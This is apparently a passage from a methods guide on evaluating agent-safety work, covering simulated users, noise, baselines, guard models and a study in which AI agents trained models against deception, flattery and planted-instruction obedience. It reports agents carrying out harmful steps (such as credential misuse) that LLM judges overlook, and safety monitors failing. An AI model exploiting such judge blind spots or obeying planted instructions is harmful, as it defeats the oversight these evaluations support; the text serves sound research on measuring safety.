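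Some methods still beat a baseline when the test should favor the baseline. In *ConvLab-3*, Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) trained booking systems with three simulated users, including two learned ones called TUS and GenTUS. When tested with TUS, the system trained with GenTUS succeeded 86% of the time, and the system trained with TUS succeeded 79% of the time. When tested with GenTUS, they succeeded 63% and 59% of the time, respectively. Being tested on the simulator it was trained with can't explain the GenTUS-trained system's lead on TUS, so this is good evidence for training with GenTUS, at least among simulators of this sort.

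### When training stops can change the answer

A crossed evaluation measures the methods at only one point in training, so it is useful to repeat it as training continues. If a system's score rises on the simulator it trains with but falls on another, that is a sign that it has begun to fit the training simulator's quirks. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained restaurant dialogue systems with a learned simulated user and tested them after 1,000 and 4,000 practice conversations. The average success rate rose from 95.4% to 96.6% with that user but fell from 97.3% to 94.0% with a rule-based one. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes the same pattern in a modern agent. The agent's training reward rose faster when the simulated user's replies varied little, but its performance got worse when a different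 language model played the user.

An apparent home advantage can also disappear. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained a small shopping-support agent with either a 20-billion-parameter or a 120-billion-parameter model as the customer. They tested it with both customers after four and eight epochs, or passes through the training tasks:

| Customer in training | Epochs | Success with the smaller customer | Success with the larger customer |
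|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 4 | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| Larger | 4 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| Smaller | 8 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Larger | 8 | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four epochs, each agent outscored the other with its own customer, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, so the crossed difference was 12.7. After eight epochs, the crossed difference was −3.0, so whether a team reported a home advantage would have depended on how long it trained.

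But the advantage may not have existed in the first place. The test had only 34 tasks, run three times, and scores varied between rounds with a standard deviation of up to 9.5 points. The uncertainty on the 12.7-point figure is roughly 16 points either way. Bao and colleagues also trained each agent only once, and they don't treat either customer's advantage as stable.

### Replace the shared ingredient and rerun

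If one ingredient on the list looks responsible, the most direct check is to remove it. Replacing it in the test usually takes less work than rebuilding the method. If the ingredient is a judge, researchers may only need to have another model re-mark the stored records, as Choi and colleagues did for Membrane. Changing a simulator requires new runs. When Peng and colleagues replaced the simulator's traffic, PDM-Closed lost its lead on hard scenes.

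The baseline has to be rerun along with the method, because a new simulator changes both scores. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, although nobody had trained the agent with either one. So if a method loses 9 points after a change of simulator, the loss is evidence of overlap only if the baseline loses fewer.

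Replacing a whole simulator also changes many other things, such as the user's vocabulary, patience and knowledge. In their main experiments, Bao and colleagues therefore kept the same simulated customer but replaced about 40% of the sentences in its replies with the word "inaudible" before the agent saw them. The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same, so any effect had to come from the missing information.

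When the replies became incomplete, an agent trained with complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2%, and one trained with incomplete replies fell from 47.1% to 39.2%. The agent trained with complete replies scored higher in both tests, so these results don't favour training with incomplete ones. All four scores are worth reporting because the crossed difference alone would hide this. It is about 5 points in the direction we would expect from overlap, and the second agent's smaller drop looks like robustness.

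Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing only with simulators that neither method used in training. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user and agents trained with a purpose-built simulator, using nine other models as the users in the test. The purpose-built simulator produced better agents with all nine and raised the average score from 26.1 to 29.5. This design prevents either method from benefiting from a test on its own training simulator, which is enough for choosing between the two, but it doesn't measure how large that benefit would be.

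### Compare insiders with outsiders

When the test can't be rebuilt, but some of the tested models helped create it and others didn't, comparing the two groups is an easy substitute. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) includes this comparison for a benchmark that measures how often coding agents end up writing insecure code. Three of the nine tested models had been on a panel that helped create the test cases. The average failure rate was 60.1% for those three and 69.9% for the other six. Steinberg and Gal wrote that they could not rule out circularity and claimed only "no detectable advantage at this sample size".

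That claim is suitably modest, but Steinberg and Gal describe the panel's members as trailing the others when the members' failure rate was almost 10 points lower. A lower failure rate is better on a safety test, so the members looked safer, as they would if insiders had an advantage.

Chance could still explain the gap. Of the 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, 13 give a gap at least this large in either direction, so a random choice would produce one about 15% of the time. The insiders may also be better models. Each had a lower failure rate than the outsider from the same company, but each was also the newer or more capable of the two.

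With so few models, this check can detect only a very large advantage. The check would be more informative if the benchmark's creators had recorded which model proposed each case. They could then run a crossed evaluation, comparing a model's results on its own cases with its results on the other models' cases, and comparing the outsiders' results on the same two sets.

### Measure the noise

All of these checks measure a difference between differences, which is noisy. The simplest way to measure the noise is to rerun the unchanged baseline. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran the same small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks in each of two separate sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. This difference of 1.2 percentage points was due only to chance, so beating this baseline by the same amount would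 not have shown that a new method was better.

A single rerun can mislead, however. Bao and colleagues evaluated one trained agent three times and got 46.1%, 37.3% and 37.3%. The agent appeared to have a large lead over another agent after the first run, but the lead vanished once they pooled all three.

Rerunning the baseline also measures only one source of noise. In Nguyen's experiment, the agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 could vary from run to run. Changing the tasks adds more variation. Three modified agents beat the baseline by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points on one set of 48 tasks, but on new tasks the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and 4.1 points, and none met the standard Nguyen had set beforehand.

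Training also adds noise. Kreyssig and colleagues trained five systems with the same rule-based user, changing only the random starting point. When tested with the learned user, the five averaged 45.5%, but the best reached 71.5%. A crossed evaluation with one training run per method could therefore be wrong by tens of points, however many test cases it used.

How many cases does it take to see a 5-point bias? For independent cases and the usual 5% significance level, this formula gives an 80% chance of detecting it:

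cases per score = 7.84 × number of scores × p(1 − p) / bias²

Here p is the typical success rate and the bias is a fraction, so 5 points is 0.05. If p is 50%, a simple comparison of two methods, which involves two scores, needs 7.84 × 2 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 cases for each method, to detect a 5-point bias. A crossed difference involves four scores, so it needs about 3,140 cases for each score, or more than 12,500 runs in total. With 50 cases per score, the size of AutoSafe's own test set, a crossed evaluation could reliably detect only a bias of about 40 points or more.

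Giving both methods the same cases reduces these numbers, because only the cases on which the methods disagree carry information. For a simple comparison:

cases needed = 7.84 × share of cases with different results / bias²

If the methods get different results on 20% of cases, about 630 cases are enough to detect a 5-point difference. Nguyen used this kind of matched design to check whether four differences between the prompts in a home-made test and those in the official one affected the agent's score. Each version had 924 runs on the same 231 tasks, and the margin of error was about 2.5 points either way. The experiment found no effect, but it couldn't exclude a loss of up to 5.1 points from one of the differences. Very few safety studies are this large, so "we found no sign of overlap" will often mean only that the study was too small to detect it, which a confidence interval would show.

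### What these checks cannot find

Every check described here compares one test with another, so none can reveal an assumption that all the available tests share. If both simulators' results for method A are off by the same amount, that error cancels out of the crossed difference along with A's true value.

The first crossed evaluation, a 2005 study, contained an example. All three simulated customers would answer any number of questions at once, so all three trained systems opened by asking for the origin, destination, date and time together. In each turn, these systems asked for more than 90% of the details they still lacked, while the hand-written systems asked for between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have misunderstood or hung up. No combination of system and simulated customer could reveal this problem, and Schatzmann and colleagues noticed it only by comparing the systems'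 behaviour with records of real conversations.

Today's simulated users have a similar fault. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start than people did, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent higher. An agent that copes badly with vague or annoyed customers could therefore pass a crossed evaluation, however many such models it used. This also limits the result from *MIMESIS*, since all nine of its test users were simulated.

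Checking each simulator for realism doesn't solve the problem either. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user was altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of three existing sets of simulator quality checks detected it. A crossed evaluation could have caught the bias, because an unaltered simulated user would have ranked the agents differently. It could not have caught the bias if every simulated user had favoured the same agent.

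Records of real events help, but they have gaps too. Schatzmann and colleagues tried to score their trained systems without a simulator. They checked whether real conversations went better when the hand-written system happened to act as the trained one would. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.28 for the best of the three. None of the hand-written systems had asked for everything at once, so the records couldn't show how callers would have reacted to that. For the office filter, past frauds could reveal attacks that neither mock bank can represent, but not how criminals will behave once the filter is in place.

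## What does an independent baseline look like in agent-safety research?

Few studies of agents have a fully independent baseline, so it is more useful to ask how independent a baseline is in four respects: who built it, what it assumes, what data went into it, and who or what scores it.

A baseline can be independent of the proposed method in some ways but not others. Suppose the office filter's engineers compare it with a guard model from another company. If both teams trained on labels from judge model X, and X also scores the test, the two systems have different builders but share a data source and a scorer. A rule that blocks every payment shares no data or assumptions with the filter, even if the filter's own engineers write it. Who built a baseline therefore matters less than its data, assumptions and scorer, though the builder is often the easiest to identify and a good clue to the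 rest.

### Answering "unsafe" every time

The simplest independent baseline is a rule that ignores its input. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks used to test AgentDoG, asks a model to read records of agents' work and label each one safe or unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran it on 21 models and compared their F1 scores with the score for answering "unsafe" every time. Always answering "unsafe" scored 0.690, which was higher than the scores of five of the models (0.30 to 0.57).

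F1 combines recall and precision, as described earlier. Answering "unsafe" every time gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that really are unsafe, so:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, which makes π 0.527 and F1 0.690.

The metric allows this because harmless records affect the score only when they cause false alarms. Even flagging all of them here leaves precision at 53%. Missing unsafe records can lower the score far more. A model that caught 40% of them with no false alarms would score only 0.57.

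OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.702, almost the same as flagging every record, even though it wrongly flagged just 3% of the harmless records and, judging from its other results, caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe records caught and the share of harmless records passed, separates the two clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.5 for flagging everything.

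Wang and colleagues found that all five models that scored below the constant answer could still tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The trivial baseline exposed a fault in the metric, which researchers can avoid by publishing both error rates. The same baseline can be calculated for published results. In the AgentDoG developers' tests, the guard PolyGuard had an F1 of 67 on R-Judge, slightly below what it would have scored by flagging every record, assuming the same mix of records.

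For agents that act, one independent baseline is an agent that does nothing. The benchmark τ-bench tests agents that serve airline or shop customers. Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The problem was much smaller in the shop tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing passes 5 of 115.

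A trivial baseline takes minutes to run, and its F1 score can be calculated from the formula without running anything. Beating it shows that a method's score could not have come from giving the same answer every time. But this is a very low bar, and a method that clears it may still be worse than adding a sentence to the agent's instructions.

### A prompt or a general model, with a fair chance

Without buying anything new, most companies that want a safer agent can already write a safety prompt or ask a general-purpose language model to check each action. Neither approach relies on the proposed method's training data or list of risks. A comparison with them tests whether a specialised method adds anything to what a customer already has.

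These baselines are easy to handicap by accident. *GuardianAgentBench* compared the three guardrails described earlier with a safety prompt modelled on one from another benchmark. The guardrails did better with all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, but only the guardrails targeted failures already seen on this benchmark. Among the stronger models, more than half the failures were required tool calls that the agent left out. One of the guardrails checks for these omissions, while a borrowed safety prompt may well not cover them. A fairer baseline would be the best prompt somebody could write in an afternoon with the same list of failures.

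*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats tuning as part of the method. It says every competitor should get a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily identical settings. It recommends reporting the range of settings tried for each competitor and the number of trials. In *RePolicy* (2026), which introduces a guard that selects and applies safety policies, all the general models received the same prompt and randomness setting. That is fair among the general models, but the guard had more opportunity to do well if the developers tried many versions of it and only one version of the shared prompt.

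A baseline may also have less training data than the proposed method. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on safe answers that they generate themselves. SafePath had the smallest training set of the baselines, so *ThinkSafe* retrained it on the same prompts as its own method. Harmful answers then averaged 11.5% for SafePath and 4.5% for ThinkSafe. The amount of data therefore can't explain the lead, though the retraining kept SafePath's original recipe, which might not be the best one for a larger set.

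General models make surprisingly strong guards. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small model to check both completed records and single tool calls before they run. These are some of their accuracy figures:

| Guard | ATBench (records) | R-Judge (records) | ASSE Security (records) | TS-Bench-Dojo (single calls) | TS-Bench-Harm (single calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 71.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 95.7% | 73.8% |
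| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 91.8% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 63.5% | 90.2% | 92.6% | 94.6% | 71.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 64.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% | 65.2% | 56.4% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 61.9% | 88.7% | 71.7% | 53.7% | 51.2% |

StepGuard matches GPT-5.4 on average on completed records and beats it by a few points on single calls. It would look like a large advance if it were compared only with ShieldAgent and AgentDoG. The tie on completed records depends on ATBench, where StepGuard leads GPT-5.4 by 5 points. It trails by about 3 points on each of the other two sets of records. Zheng and colleagues followed ATBench's scheme of tools and risk types when they generated their training data.

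StepGuard has only 4 billion parameters, so matching much larger models makes it useful to anyone who must check every tool call quickly and cheaply. This is a claim about efficiency, so it requires a comparison at equal cost or equal speed. A general model that takes ten times as long per call may be impractical as a filter, however accurate it is.

Neither general model is fully independent of StepGuard. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers that StepGuard was trained to imitate, and Qwen3.5 comes from the same company as the model that Zheng and colleagues started from. Both could share errors with StepGuard that none of these tests would reveal. It would have been useful to add a general model that had no part in the training.

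### Baselines that a machine builds

Researchers have an incentive not to work hard on their own baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build the baselines instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that each proposed a new deep learning method, published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program that could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use any pretrained model. A separate scorer that held the test answers graded the program's predictions.

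They measured how much of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor the new baseline recovered:

baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published method's score − trivial score)

A baseline's strength is the share of the published method's improvement over a trivial predictor that the baseline also achieves. If the trivial predictor scores 50, the published method 90 and the baseline 88, the strength is 95%. Over the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. In 12 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method.

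The result is strong evidence that many published gains were smaller than they looked, although the baselines were not always simple, since nearly a third of the successful programs used a neural-network library. For most tasks, the documentation Claude read also included the published score, which gave it a target. Finally, 23 of the 180 attempts produced no usable predictions, but counting those as zero leaves the median unchanged.

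The method also covers only tasks in the physical and life sciences that have labelled examples with a right answer for each. Labelling an agent's record as safe or unsafe has the same form, so automatic baselines could plausibly help test guard models like AgentDoG, though Ellington and colleagues did not try this. A filter in a working agent is further from what they tested, because blocking one action changes what the agent does next, and there is no fixed list of cases to predict.

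An automatic baseline is built independently of the proposed method and usually makes different assumptions, but it learns from the same training data and faces the same test. If the training and test labels are wrong in the same way, the baseline will learn the error too. In a smaller experiment on nine tasks, the median strength fell from 0.88 to 0.17 when Claude received no training data, so most of the strength evidently came from the data.

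### Running real tools

A test can avoid a simulator's errors by letting the agent use real software on a sealed-off computer. The benchmark that Vijayvargiya and colleagues built, described earlier because its two scoring methods reversed a ranking, takes this approach. Each task comes in a container, which holds its own files, programs and websites and can be thrown away afterwards.

The team wrote 80 tasks by hand, each with its own script for checking the outcome. GPT-4o then varied the social setting to produce 356 tasks, which the team checked by hand. The tools don't depend on a simulator, but any colleagues or customers the agent can message do, because language models play them. The 356 tasks don't represent 356 separate hazards, because the variations keep the main difficulty of the original 80.

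The scripts and the LLM judge, GPT-4.1, fail in different ways. The scripts miss failed attempts and harm that consists only of what the agent writes. The judge can miss a small, concrete act. Depending on the agent's model, it rated a run safe in 6% to 15% of tasks when the script had found real damage. These cases often involved passwords and other credentials. The rate was highest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, possibly because more capable agents complete a harmful step without the fumbling that would draw a judge's attention.

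People found far more unsafe behavior than the judge did. Two experts reviewed a sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o:

| Verdict | Human experts | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 71.7% | 35.9% |
| Safe | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| Never reached the hazard | 20.7% | 42.4% |

The judge often classified an agent as stuck because of an error message, when the agent had recovered and then done something unsafe. It also missed cases where the agent carried out a harmful request without ever agreeing to it in words. The experts rated about 90% of the runs that reached the hazard as unsafe. In the main results for GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 66% and the scripts' was 33%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat the published rates as lower bounds. Comparing models would require knowing whether the judge missed as much with each of them, but the sample covers only one model.

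Real execution rules out the possibility that a method succeeded only because a language model made up convenient tool replies. It takes a lot of work because every task needs its own environment and script, and the team usually had to correct the scripts several times after seeing what agents did. The corrected scripts may work best on agents similar to those the team had watched.

Program checks can also be badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to review ten popular agent benchmarks and found faults in how seven of them check whether a task has succeeded. On one programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. A scorer can be tested without new model runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes replaying an old, successful τ-bench run and then changing one database entry. The score correctly fell from 1 to 0.

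### A different test may measure something else

Replacing a test that shares the method's assumptions with one built by other researchers helps only if both measure the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, passing only 4% of them. These results are compatible because judging records and refusing harmful work are different skills. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe, so a weak model can score well.

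AgentHarm scores more closely matched scores on a set of forbidden requests disguised with known tricks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge. This agreement is informative because different groups built the two tests and both measure compliance with harmful requests. Both used OpenAI models as judges, but that probably explains little of the correlation, which fell only to 0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal measure from a Gemini judge. With so few models, the uncertainty is large, and a range that allows for similarities among models from the same company runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

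### A hidden benchmark and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is an ambitious attempt to test safety methods against outside comparisons. In it, AI agents devised ways to train safer models, working on ten faults that included deception, flattery of the user and obedience to planted instructions. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small open model, trying them and sharing the results.

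A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never received the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that training had covered:

share covered = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

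Each fault had another benchmark that stayed hidden, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. They nearly always reduced the fault in audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues turned the ideas into working programs, trained a model with each and scored it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

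The three comparisons differ along the four lines:

| | Hidden benchmark | Petri audit | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Mostly outside groups, though Chen and colleagues chose it | Chen and colleagues wrote the instructions | Outside researchers wrote the ideas, and Chen and colleagues implemented them |
| What it shares with the agents' methods | For two faults, it is another part of a benchmark that the agents were optimising | The definition of each fault | Much of the same published research |
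| What data or feedback went in | The agents received none of it | Nobody used it to choose a method | People received no scores, while the agents scored about 150 methods |
| What scores it | A rule or an LLM judge, depending on the benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The benchmarks that the agents were optimising |

### How independent was each comparison?

Results on the hidden benchmark are good evidence that the agents' methods did more than fit the tests they were optimised on. For planted instructions, for instance, the agents optimised their methods on simple text tasks, while the hidden benchmark used an agent with tools. The evidence is weaker for power-seeking, where the hidden test consists of other games from the same collection, and for privacy, where it covers a different regulation from the same benchmark. In both cases, quirks of the original benchmark could have carried over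 to the hidden test.

An additional experiment shows that testing a method only on the benchmark it was optimised for can make it look more successful than it is. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for planted instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning that the model got worse on the second. Three more teams each optimised a single benchmark of harmful requests, and their gains disappeared almost completely on the others.

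Chen and colleagues also kept the audit out of method selection. They used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, then treated the audit as the final test of that method. The auditor and judge were a Claude model, as were the agents that invented the methods. A Claude judge might favour answers in Claude's style, but the rules forbade training on text from the agents or any larger model, which removes the most obvious way for the trained model to pick up that style. In a further experiment, the agents optimised Petri scores directly. Their model came close to Anthropic's released model on Petri, 65% against 72%, but the audit could no longer serve as an outside test because it was the training target.

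The baseline in all these checks was an untrained model. Beating it on a hidden benchmark shows that a method works to some extent, but not that it works better than a standard technique. The methods may also have made the models worse in other ways. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, and the check on general abilities could have missed a drop of as much as 11 to 13 points.

The comparison with people is much less even. The researchers submitted a written idea and got no second try. The agents got a score after every attempt, and their result is the best of about 150, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. The agents had also spent hours adapting their methods to the benchmarks used in the comparison. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. One or two rounds of feedback might have changed that. Chen and colleagues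 acknowledge the difference and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show that an agent at about $4 an hour can test far more ideas than a person at $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that was fairer to the human ideas. They started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from whatever the agents chose, with the same tools and scoring. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the human starting ideas were about as good as the agents' own, and that the agents' lead in the main comparison came largely from repeated tries. The agents were free to abandon the human idea, though, so the result isn't conclusive. A direct test would give both sides the same number of scored attempts and compare the results on the hidden benchmark.

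### Standards for human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that existing practice was not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They recommend ways to design, run and report human baselines, and provide a checklist.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, has requirements that would also suit agent safety. A report should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and their working conditions. It should also describe any important difference between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and supply another point of reference.

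Chen and colleagues meet most of these requirements. They report the number of people, their experience and pay, the company that recruited them, the time limit and the lack of feedback. These details let a reader see that the comparison was uneven. A study could meet every reporting requirement and still make an unfair comparison, for example by giving one side 150 tries and the other side one.

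A human baseline is most useful when people do the same job as the method. For the office filter, that means giving bookkeepers the same proposed payment, the same request and a realistic amount of time. If they catch a fraud that the filter missed, that fraud was possible to catch. But skilled people are expensive and get tired. They may also be more careful in a study than in their normal work, which would make the baseline too strong.

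### Redesigning the office filter's evaluation

Suppose the filter's engineers start with the dependent evaluation from the last section, in which they used the same mock bank, list of five frauds, judge X and model Y to build the filter and to test it. They also chose the best of ten versions by its score on the 100 attacks they use for the final result.

All that the engineers can claim is that, in their own mock bank and according to judge X, the best of ten versions reduced successful attacks of five known types from 40 to 10. Each replacement below adds something to that claim:

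| Dependent ingredient | Replacement | What the engineers can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X marks the runs | A script that searches the bank's ledger for payments to the attacker | The filter prevents fraudulent payments, including any that judge X would have overlooked |
| The engineers chose the best version on the test cases | One set of cases for choosing a version and another for a single final test | The score doesn't come from picking the luckiest of ten versions |
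| The attacks come from the engineers' list of five frauds | Attacks by somebody who has not seen the list or the filter's rules | The filter stops frauds that its designers did not have in mind |
| Model Y writes the supplier's emails | Emails by people or by an unrelated model | The filter copes with messages that its own model would not have written |
| The mock bank is the only environment | Another group's environment, or a real bank's test system | The gain does not depend on quirks of the mock bank |
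| The only baseline is no filter | A rule that blocks every payment, a safety prompt and a general model as guard, all with a fair chance | The filter is better than what a customer could set up alone |
| Nobody knows how well a person would do | Bookkeepers who approve or reject the same payments | The filter comes within a known distance of careful human work |

The ledger script is the best place to start because it can re-score the saved runs without new runs. A new environment takes the most work. If the rival filter's builders have their own environment, a crossed evaluation would use both.

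A team of two or three could do a smaller version in about a week. They freeze the filter, then ask a colleague from outside the project to write 100 attacks and 100 ordinary invoices. They write the ledger script and try it on one run they know is safe and one they know is unsafe. They test four set-ups: no filter, the rule that blocks everything, the filter, and a general model with a page of instructions. Someone who wants the general model to beat the filter should write that page and get ten tries at it on separate practice cases, because the filter had ten versions. Finally, two people independently read 30 of the runs to look for harm that the script can't detect.

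If a new attack exposes a gap, the fix has to wait for the next version of the filter and a new set of cases. AgentTrust's second benchmark instead tested the repaired rules on the same cases again.

The (invented) results might be:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeed, of 100 | Ordinary invoices paid, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 38 | 80 |
| Block every payment | 0 | 0 |
| General model with a page of instructions | 21 | 73 |
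| The filter | 18 | 75 |

The filter now stops about half of the attacks instead of three-quarters. A hundred attacks are enough to show that it beats having no filter, but too few to rank it against the general model. If the two give different results on 20 of the 100 attacks, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more, according to the formula for matched cases in the last section. The measured difference is 3 points.

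The method and the baseline still share the mock bank, so the claim should mention it: "In our mock bank, on 100 attacks by a colleague who had not seen our rules, the filter reduced successful attacks from 38 to 18. A general model with a page of instructions did about as well." If the filter is much faster or cheaper than the general model, that may be the best reason to buy it. The team can measure speed and cost on the runs they already have.
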